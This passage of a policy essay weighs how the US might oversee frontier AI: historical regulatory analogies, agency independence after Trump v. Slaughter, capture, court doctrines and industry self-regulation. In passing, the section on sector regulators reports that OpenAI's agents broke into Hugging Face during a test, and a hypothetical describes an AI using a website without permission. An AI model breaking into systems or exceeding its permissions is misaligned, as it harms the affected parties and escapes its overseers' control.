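The commercial internet of the 1990s is a better example of restraint. The Clinton administration said in 1997 that the private sector should lead, and American companies went on to dominate search, online shopping and social media. But Congress was partly responsible for that restraint. A 1996 law, usually known as Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Without it, judges would have decided who was responsible, and many websites might have faced ruinous claims.

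Critics think Americans lost privacy because Congress didn't pass a general privacy law for companies. In 1973 a government advisory committee proposed that there should be no secret databases and that people should be able to see and correct their own records. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Congress applied these principles to federal agencies the next year, but not to companies. It then passed narrow laws after particular scandals, including one on video rental records after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. The FTC tried to fill the gap with its general powers. In 2000, after finding that only a fifth of the websites it sampled followed the basic privacy principles, it asked Congress for a law and didn't get one.

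Europe's experience suggests that a privacy law would have done some harm. When the EU's stricter data rules took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to Janssen, Kesler and colleagues in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Many of the lost apps had few users, but a few might have become popular. The study measures the harm from the rules, and there is no equally good measure of the benefit of the extra privacy.

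The history of over-the-counter derivatives gives less support to restraint. These are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper in which she asked whether the market needed more rules. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the Federal Reserve chairman, Alan Greenspan, objected that even asking could unsettle the market, and Congress temporarily blocked her agency from acting.

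In 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from federal regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. By the end of 2007, the face value of one type, credit default swaps, had reached about $58 trillion, up from $6 trillion three years earlier. The insurer AIG had sold huge numbers of them without holding enough money to pay out. In September 2008 the government began a rescue that eventually made $182 billion available to the company.

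Investigators disagreed about how much the derivatives mattered. The majority of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Three of the four dissenters gave more weight to a global credit bubble, and the fourth mainly blamed federal housing policy. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which normally oversaw savings banks, was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group but failed to understand the danger. The case illustrates the risks of both congressional restraint and relying on an existing agency without the right expertise.

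The 2000 law also preempted state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Congress gave Born's old agency power over most of this market in 2010, twelve years after she raised the question.

### Why the sample misleads

Officials have a strong reason to delay approving drugs. If they approve a dangerous one, its victims can be identified and their families can testify, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a rejected drug had been available. Many other drugs are never made, so they never reach the regulator. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that congressional hearings attacking its approvals had become too frequent to count. Seidman reports that Schmidt couldn't find a single hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

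But the harm a regulator prevents is just as hard to see. If Kelsey had worked at an agency that quietly blocked thalidomide worldwide, hardly anyone would remember the drug.

A regulator's effect is even harder to judge when disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has a 1% chance of disaster each year, and a regulator would cut that to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years would be about 82% without the regulator and 90% with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the regulator was working, even though it had halved the annual risk.

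Governments also tend to create regulators after disasters. An unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whatever the government does, so a new agency can look effective when it has changed nothing. People remember the internet as a success for light regulation partly because it thrived, and they have mostly forgotten the lightly regulated products that failed.

Researchers can partly get around these problems by comparing countries, as Grabowski and colleagues did. They should eventually be able to compare Europe and the United States on AI in the same way, but the results will be hard to interpret. If a company delays a product in Europe, the cause might be privacy or competition law instead of the AI Act. And if EU rules make a model safer, Americans who use the same model will benefit too.

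### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

| Case | Few developers? | Rapid change? | General use? | Possible catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | No | No, a new drug often takes ten years | No, each has specific medical uses | Yes, but harm usually builds up patient by patient |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Airliners | Yes | No | No | Limited, although one flaw can affect a whole fleet |
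| Chemical plant security | No, thousands of sites | No | No | Yes |
| The 1990s internet | No | Yes | Yes | Not obviously |
| Derivatives | Yes, a few large banks dominated | Yes | Partly, across much of finance | Yes, but financial |

Derivatives share more of these features with frontier AI than drugs and reactors do, though drugs and reactors come up most often in the debate. Banks could invent a new contract in weeks, a few firms handled most of the business, and one firm's failure could hurt people who had never heard of it. The comparison is limited because a derivative can't copy itself or break into a hospital's computers, and a government can rescue a bank with money.

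The case for regulating AI like drugs is that the two are developed in similar ways. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, argues that their development fits the FDA's checkpoints well. A regulator could ask for evidence before training, before testing with users and before release. But an AI model, unlike a pill, may change after approval. FDA trials also test whether a drug treats a particular disease, and there is no equivalent test for a model that people use to write letters, design proteins and find flaws in software.

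Nuclear power is a better comparison for the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and found that critics have good reasons to object to the comparison. AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, private companies do most of the work, and the technology changes quickly. It is also harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, because a stolen copy of a model fits on a hard drive. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also informative.

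The finding about drug thresholds may transfer best to AI, with two complications. The FDA could be lenient with a treatment for pancreatic cancer and strict with one for prostate cancer because they are different products for different patients. A single AI model might help one user look for a cancer drug and another design a virus, so any threshold for the whole model would be too strict for the first user or too lenient for the second. Also, a dying patient who tries a risky drug is mostly accepting a risk to themselves, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would be strangers who never agreed to the risk.

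A regulator could avoid part of this problem by setting different rules for different users, instead of approving or rejecting the whole model. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, by limiting access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. For a model that anyone can download, though, a regulator would still have to make a single decision for everyone.

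## Who would control the agency?

An official who could decide whether a new AI model goes on sale would come under a lot of pressure. The president would choose that official, AI companies would supply most of the evidence, and judges could overturn the official's decisions. Supporters of a new agency used to answer most worries about this pressure by promising to make the agency independent, but since June 2026 Congress has had much less power to do that.

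### What the Supreme Court decided

For decades, Congress made agencies independent by giving them several heads with fixed terms and protection from being fired at will. The FTC was the standard example. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, and they serve seven-year terms. The law let a president fire a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC acted more like a legislature or a court than like part of the executive branch.

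In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so the president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it on his behalf.

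The Court counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing companies on behalf of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect the members of any commission with powers like these from being fired without cause. An AI regulator would almost certainly have at least one of these powers. A president could therefore fire its head for blocking a model or refusing to block one.

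The ruling may leave room for bodies whose powers are only "investigative and informative". An office that tested models and published the results might qualify, as might one that investigated AI incidents. But Congress couldn't count on it. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and can't fine anyone, among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt.

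The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception so far. Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could protect Fed governors from removal without cause. It also held that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She can stay in office while lower courts consider the facts.

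Roberts justified the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept at a distance from the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies. Testing AI models has no obvious precedent of this kind, so copying the Fed's structure probably wouldn't give an AI agency the Fed's independence.

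Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every current proposal for an AI regulator would put it under an official whom the president can fire. Some of the proposals include no protection against this. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would create a cabinet department, and presidents have always been able to fire cabinet secretaries. The bill would cover models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, and the secretary would adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could press the secretary to set a threshold that exempted a friendly company.

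MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, argues that the ruling changes little. The FTC was never fully independent, since presidents already chose its members and chair. According to Weil's *Same as the Old Boss*, the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was calling it the "Trump-Vance FTC" before the decision.

But commissioners from the other party could at least object in public. The FTC now has two members, both Republicans, and there is no realistic chance of a Democrat joining them under Trump, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC* (2026). Losing dissenters could matter even more at an AI agency, because much of its evidence would be confidential and a dissenting commissioner might be the only critic of the president who had seen it.

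There is also a case for presidential control. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision, but they can't vote out a commissioner. A former head of the White House office that reviews regulations argues in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) that more presidential oversight of independent agencies will lead to better policy. In 2025, Trump ordered these agencies to follow the same analysis and review requirements as other agencies. For an AI regulator, such a review might catch a badly designed rule before it did much damage, but it would also give companies another office to lobby.

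### Which protections are left?

Congress could still require several people to agree before an agency acts. For example, a five-member AI commission could be limited to three members from any one party and need four votes to block a model. The president's party then couldn't punish a company by blocking its model without at least one vote from outside the party.

The president could get around this by firing the two members from the other party and leaving their seats empty. The commission then couldn't block anything. If it were a licensing body that needed four votes to approve a model, it couldn't approve anything either. After Trump fired one of its members, the National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases. A voting rule like this might protect companies from a vindictive president, but it wouldn't protect the public from a president who didn't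 want the commission to work.

Staggered terms limit the president less than they used to because the president no longer has to wait for a term to end to replace a commissioner. They still spread out the appointments, and the Senate can refuse to confirm a replacement it considers unqualified or too loyal. But if it refuses too often, the commission again runs out of members.

Dedicated funding protects an agency mainly from Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Fed he wouldn't take the next instalment. Fees from AI companies could likewise keep an agency open through a budget fight, but a hostile director could still refuse to spend the money.

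Civil service law gives most ordinary staff some protection. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence in *Slaughter* that presidents can weaken it by classifying more jobs as policy positions. He added that a 2026 rule did this to "tens of thousands" of jobs. An AI tester in one of those jobs might hesitate to report that a favoured company's model was dangerous.

The best remaining protections are probably published standards, deadlines, written reasons and court review. They apply whoever runs the agency, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose general procedures of this kind. Judges can also question whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its explanation seemed contrived.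 But that case took more than a year, and an AI company with a model waiting for release might prefer giving the president what he wanted to suing.

### Could a president use approvals as a weapon?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) shows how a president could gain influence over companies that need an agency's approval. In 2025 the film company Skydance needed the FCC's approval to buy Paramount, which owns CBS. That July, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Skydance then promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints about CBS's news coverage, and the FCC approved the deal later that month. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the approval. Even if he was right, a company waiting for such an approval has an obvious reason to please the president. An AI developer that needed a licence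 for every new model would be in that position several times a year.

Presidents of both parties have faced this temptation, and an agency's independence has never fully protected it. In 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, challengers, some with ties to Nixon, applied to take over the *Post*'s two Florida stations. The *Post* kept both licences after a long and expensive fight.

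AI gives a president another reason to interfere, because people ask chatbots about politics. Trump has already ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of ideological neutrality. That order covers only government purchases, but an official who controlled releases could apply the same pressure to the models everyone else uses. A company could challenge this under the First Amendment and might well win, but probably not before its planned release date.

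Gorsuch worries about what a president can do with several agencies at once. A company that has angered the White House might survive an investigation by one regulator, but then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution based on the rules of a third. An AI agency would give the president another regulator to use in this way.

He also points out that Congress can't easily take these powers back. A president will usually veto a bill that reduces his authority, so Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to reclaim a power it gave away by a simple majority. This is one of the strongest arguments against creating an agency now. A president might well sign a bill that corrected a bad computing threshold, but he'd have a personal reason to block one that took away his influence over AI releases.

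Requiring Congress to renew the agency's authority regularly, as Gavoor suggests, would help because a president couldn't use a veto to preserve an expiring power.

#### Do presidents already have this power?

A common argument is that presidents already have power over AI companies without a new agency. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026 without any AI statute. Presidents can also influence technology companies without a formal order. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on November 12 during a security scandal, and that the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they did so within days. No law gives a president a say in who runs Nvidia, but his administration decides which chips the company can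 export.

So a government that leaves companies alone is the wrong baseline for judging a politicised AI agency. But a statute wouldn't necessarily reduce the president's leverage, because it could give him new powers as well as new rules.

| What could an official do? | With no AI statute | Under a licensing law | Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Americans from using a model | Only indirectly, through export controls | Yes, by refusing or delaying approval | Yes, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
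| Act without giving reasons | Often | Yes, if delay alone is enough to block a release | Not for a final order, which needs written findings |
| Avoid review by a court | Usually, for export controls | Possibly, by never making a decision | For up to 45 days, apart from constitutional claims |
| Spare a favoured company | Yes | Yes, by approving its model quickly | Yes, by never issuing an order |

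The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to punish a company for long without evidence. Anthropic's draft would go further, because the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge before it could stop a model. A licensing law with no deadline would make such punishment easier, since an official could hurt a company by not acting on its application.

None of these laws would do much about favouritism. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to act against someone. If a commerce secretary ignored a warning about a friendly company's model, its competitors and the public probably couldn't sue to force an order. A duty to publish test findings and explain any decision that went against them would at least expose such favouritism.

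The FRONTIER Act would stop other officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still restrict it by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from China. To prevent a repeat of June, Congress would probably also have to limit the use of export controls on AI services or let companies challenge those controls in court.

A law with a clear standard, a deadline, quick court review and no easy way to evade it would probably leave a vindictive president with less power than he has now. But a president would also be most tempted to veto that kind of law.

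### Would AI companies capture it?

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.

Small groups with a lot at stake tend to win fights over regulation. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year, and the money goes to five companies. Each company gains $100 million a year and can afford plenty of lobbyists, while no household will spend much time fighting over $5. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, hadn't let any new major airline into the market since the board was created in 1938.

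His theory doesn't fit what happened next as well. In 1978 Congress opened the airline market over the objections of most big airlines, and the board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, supported the change.

An industry can also influence an agency through the president. According to Gorsuch's concurrence, William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, joined the FTC in 1925 with close ties to timber companies that one of its investigations had embarrassed. Removal protection later made it harder for Franklin Roosevelt to fire him.

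People often call a regulator captured when they simply dislike its decisions. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. explain what policy would have served the public
2. show that the actual policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
3. show that the industry tried to cause the change and plausibly succeeded

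They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely different regulator. Under weak capture, the industry makes regulation less useful, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Only strong capture would make an AI agency worse than inaction.

#### Costs that small developers can't afford

The cost of getting a licence could keep small developers out. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^25 operations, the Sanders–Casar threshold, would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million. Spending another $10 million on testing and lawyers would raise the developer's costs by about 70%. The same expense would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

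A $10 million compliance bill isn't far-fetched. In 2025 the FDA charged about $4.3 million just to review an application for a new drug with clinical data, and companies spend far more than that on the trials themselves. (Small companies can ask the FDA to waive the fee for their first application.)

Regulation can help large companies even when they didn't ask for it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% just after the EU's privacy rules took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained market share relative to its rivals. That is a drawback of the rules, but there is little sign that Google lobbied for them, so this case would fail the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test.

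The revenue thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would largely avoid this problem. Companies trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to choose a law that exempts start-ups. A mid-sized company approaching the threshold might still have a reason to keep its revenue below it.

#### Lobbying for and against a regulator

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic has since written its own bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that under the bill developers could pay the people who evaluate their models, which would create a conflict of interest.

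Anthropic is clearly trying to influence the law, but that alone doesn't prove regulatory capture. Its draft would place duties on Anthropic that no federal law imposes now, while removing some duties under state law. Whether that would hurt the public depends on what Congress would otherwise do, because the draft is stricter than having no federal law but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The industry is also divided. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light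 regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

Stigler's theory predicts that the largest companies will want a regulator that keeps out competitors. Altman's 2023 call for licensing fits that prediction. But *TIME* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and most of the industry's political spending seems to go towards preventing or loosening rules. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, in which companies weaken a regulator instead of using it against their rivals.

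*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. They worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda. These are informed opinions and don't prove that the industry's influence has had these effects.

New York's RAISE Act may be an example of corrosive capture. Technology companies lobbied against the original bill, and the final version lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But Governor Hochul also wanted the law to match California's, which is a respectable reason for the same change. Without better evidence of her motives, the third part of the test remains unproven.

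#### Company data and company staff

The agency would depend on companies for much of its information. They run most of the tests, they know which results look odd, and they can afford to send experts to every meeting. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Before the government published a draft rule, industry groups contacted officials about it an average of 84 times, while public interest groups did so less than once on average. An AI agency would probably hear from companies and public interest groups just as unevenly.

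Access alone doesn't prove that companies got what they wanted, and a regulator that refused to talk to them would make worse rules. Independent testers would help the agency check companies' claims instead of taking them on trust.

Staff would also move between the regulator and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. She had no power to regulate it, so her move isn't evidence of favouritism. The same move by an official who licensed models would look much more suspicious.

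Studies of other agencies disagree about how much harm results when officials leave to work for industry. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who went on to defend companies had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because winning difficult cases impressed future employers. An AI tester might also impress an employer by finding a dangerous flaw, but an official who decides whether to act on the flaw has more reason to please the company by overlooking it. Longer waiting periods before officials can join a company they regulated would reduce the problem, but would also make it harder to recruit from a small pool of people.

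Putting AI oversight in an existing department isn't necessarily safer than creating a new agency. The FRONTIER Act would put its new office in the Commerce Department, which also decides where Nvidia can sell its chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

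Lau and colleagues also relay a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that Commerce agents had investigated for months over suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Sending a case to prosecutors can also mean that officials are taking it more seriously. House Democrats are investigating Commerce Secretary Lutnick's decisions about chip exports. Their findings may be better evidence of how an AI office in his department would behave than anything in the bill.

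AI companies are spending heavily to shape the rules, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they would control a future agency so completely that the public would be better off without one.

### What would judges allow?

Courts can restrain both a president and a captured agency, but they can also stop a regulator from doing useful work. How much they would restrict an AI agency depends largely on how Congress writes the law.

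For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers the government required them to carry. The statute didn't clearly give the agency that power. The Supreme Court used the case to end *Chevron* deference, and judges now have to decide for themselves what a law means.

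Suppose Congress lets an AI agency order a shutdown after a "loss of control" but doesn't define the phrase. The agency decides that the phrase covers a case where an AI system briefly uses a website without permission, and a company sues. The agency's expertise might persuade the judge, but under *Loper Bright* the judge doesn't have to accept its view and can conclude that Congress meant something more serious. The FRONTIER Act's unclear definition of an imminent risk could cause the same kind of dispute.

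Even after the decision, judges give agencies a lot of room on technical facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress can also explicitly tell an agency to define a term. Judges then check mainly that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons.

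The major questions doctrine is a bigger danger to an agency that relies on vague authority. It requires an agency claiming an extraordinary power to show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the plan was based on an old and rarely used part of the Clean Air Act. The Court can be sceptical of presidents too. In February 2026, it ruled that a 1977 emergency law didn't allow Trump to impose tariffs.

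Under the major questions doctrine, judges would very likely treat the power to block the most advanced AI models as extraordinary. If a law only told an agency to "ensure that frontier models are safe", the agency probably couldn't use it to ban one. Congress would do better to write that the agency may prohibit the release of a covered model for a fixed period after making specific findings. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work roughly this way, so the Act is probably more vulnerable to a dispute over what "imminent" means than to a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

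Congress would also have to be careful about how the agency imposes fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks fines. An AI agency that fined companies through in-house judges might face the same objection. Requiring the agency to go to court would be legally safer but slower.

Older rules may also be open to lawsuits. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company usually has six years to challenge a federal rule from the day the rule first harms it, rather than from the day the agency issued it. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule issued in 2028. Congress could set a shorter deadline in the AI statute.

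After *Loper Bright*, Congress can most easily protect an agency's definitions by explicitly giving the agency broad authority to write them, but under *Slaughter* that authority would in practice belong to the president. Gorsuch also wants the Court to strike down more laws that let agencies make major policy choices, though most of the other justices haven't gone that far.

Putting every detail in the statute would limit the president, but some of those details would be out of date within a year or two. The most promising compromise is for Congress to write the agency's powers, the grounds for using them and the time limits into the statute, and to leave the choice of tests to the technical staff. A president could still fire the head of the agency over a decision he disliked, but the replacement would have to follow the same law.

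## Can Congress act without building a new agency?

Several proposals try to make AI safer without creating a new agency, which a president could take over. They leave the decisions to existing regulators, industry, auditors, technical experts or insurers.

| Option | Harm of an agency it mostly avoids | Harm of inaction it leaves | What Congress would have to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators | One official who can hold up every model | Danger before a model reaches any industry | Which cases no regulator covers |
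| An industry-funded body | Low federal pay and slow hiring | Companies' influence over their own tests | Who supervises the body, and under what law |
| A standards board with auditors | A president's control over the standards | Companies that ignore the standards | Who appoints the board, and what happens after a failed audit |
| Voluntary federal standards | Blocked or delayed products | The least careful company | Very little |
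| Liability with compulsory insurance | Official control over releases | Harm that is too large or too hard to trace | Who pays for which harm, and how much cover to require |

### Existing regulators

Christina Montgomery, the IBM executive who opposed a new agency at the 2023 hearing, described her alternative a week later in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would handle self-driving cars, and the Federal Railroad Administration AI on the railways, using the powers they already have. Congress would pay for more AI expertise at each agency, and a central office would advise the agencies without regulating anyone.

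Having existing agencies regulate AI in their own industries makes sense when the danger depends on how people use the AI. For example, whether a car brakes in time for a child is mostly a matter of car safety. Mistakes also do less damage under this approach, because a bad rule for cars wouldn't stop hospitals from using the same model.

Montgomery argued that AI's risk to society arises where it touches people. The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit that description. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of a model that had no customers in any industry, so a car or railway regulator would have had no reason to look at it.

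Sector regulators may also have other priorities. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has a bill that would direct the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators to set up AI labs where people could test projects with less fear of enforcement, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking*. The labs may be a good way to help banks adopt AI, but they wouldn't show whether the underlying model could attack a bank.

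Congress could act without knowing much about how models work, but the agencies would need staff who understand them. If twelve agencies each wanted ten people who could test frontier models, the government would have to find 120, and it has already had trouble keeping a director at CAISI. The agencies would probably have to share CAISI's testers.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded non-profit that regulates stockbrokers. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (FINRA, 2026).

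In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts, and AI companies would provide most of its funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

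The body could pay more than federal salary limits allow, which would help it recruit, and it could update its tests every few months. Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on tests that the body chose and revised, so Congress wouldn't have to guess at a computing threshold. But a body funded by industry would then decide which companies it regulated.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the plan. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

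The Trump administration considered its own version. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook couldn't establish who would pay for the regulator or which tests it would run. Two months later, Gadinis described the Treasury's plan as one for a body that would report to a Treasury official. The president could fire the regulator's supervisor under either arrangement.

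#### FINRA has an agency above it

The main objection is that FINRA depends on the kind of agency its admirers hope to avoid. Congress created the SEC in 1934, four years before it authorised the type of self-regulatory association that FINRA later became. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

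A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would very likely need similar supervision. Its supervisor would need a law to apply and staff who understood AI, but the SEC has no AI statute and no model testers. Congress could start with the voluntary stage, but for the mandatory stage it would have to give some federal agency new powers over AI.

Self-regulation has a mixed record, even with SEC oversight. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had enforced some rules inadequately and that traders on the Nasdaq stock market had undue influence over it. The SEC required it to give the public more representation. FINRA's current board has ten seats for industry, one for its chief executive and at least eleven for the public, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

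In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006. FINRA may be right, but its request suggests that Congress should put an AI body's public majority in the statute if it wants the majority to last.

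The SEC is also trying to take back a job it gave to self-regulatory bodies. FINRA and the stock exchanges jointly run a database of trading in American markets. The database has cost nearly $250 million a year. The SEC concluded that sharing control among 29 owners had made it hard to run, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC can propose to take over because it already has the legal authority. If a self-regulatory body for AI failed and had no agency above it, Congress would have to create a replacement during the failure.

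The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes a more sympathetic case. It says a body like FINRA could work, but compares companies paying their own evaluators to banks paying for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. It would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment, but would require the money for writing standards to come from outside the industry.

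They also point out that FINRA has never had to protect anything like a list of ways to misuse unreleased AI models, which foreign spies would badly want. A private AI body might need some of the same clearances and secure facilities that make federal hiring slow.

### A standards board like the one for accounting

Gadinis wants a private board to set standards and outside auditors to check that each company follows them. He argues that AI companies already have many of the internal procedures this would require. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent person checks that these reviews happen as the companies describe.

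His model is accounting, where professional organisations set up an international committee in 1973 to write standards. For many years it was a kind of club, and the SEC wouldn't recognise its standards until the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

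A board like this would keep the president from controlling the standards, an advantage after *Slaughter*. Congress would need little technical knowledge to set one up. It would mostly have to decide who chooses the members and what happens to a company that fails an audit, and its many lawyers could handle both.

Accounting's history also shows that such a board can't ensure honest reporting on its own. The United States already had an independent standards board and outside auditors when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had published misleading accounts for years, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved them. Congress responded by creating a new body under the SEC to inspect auditors.

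Politicians can also pressure a private standards body. In March 2009, members of Congress attacked the head of the American accounting board over rules that were forcing banks to report large losses. The board loosened the rules three weeks later.

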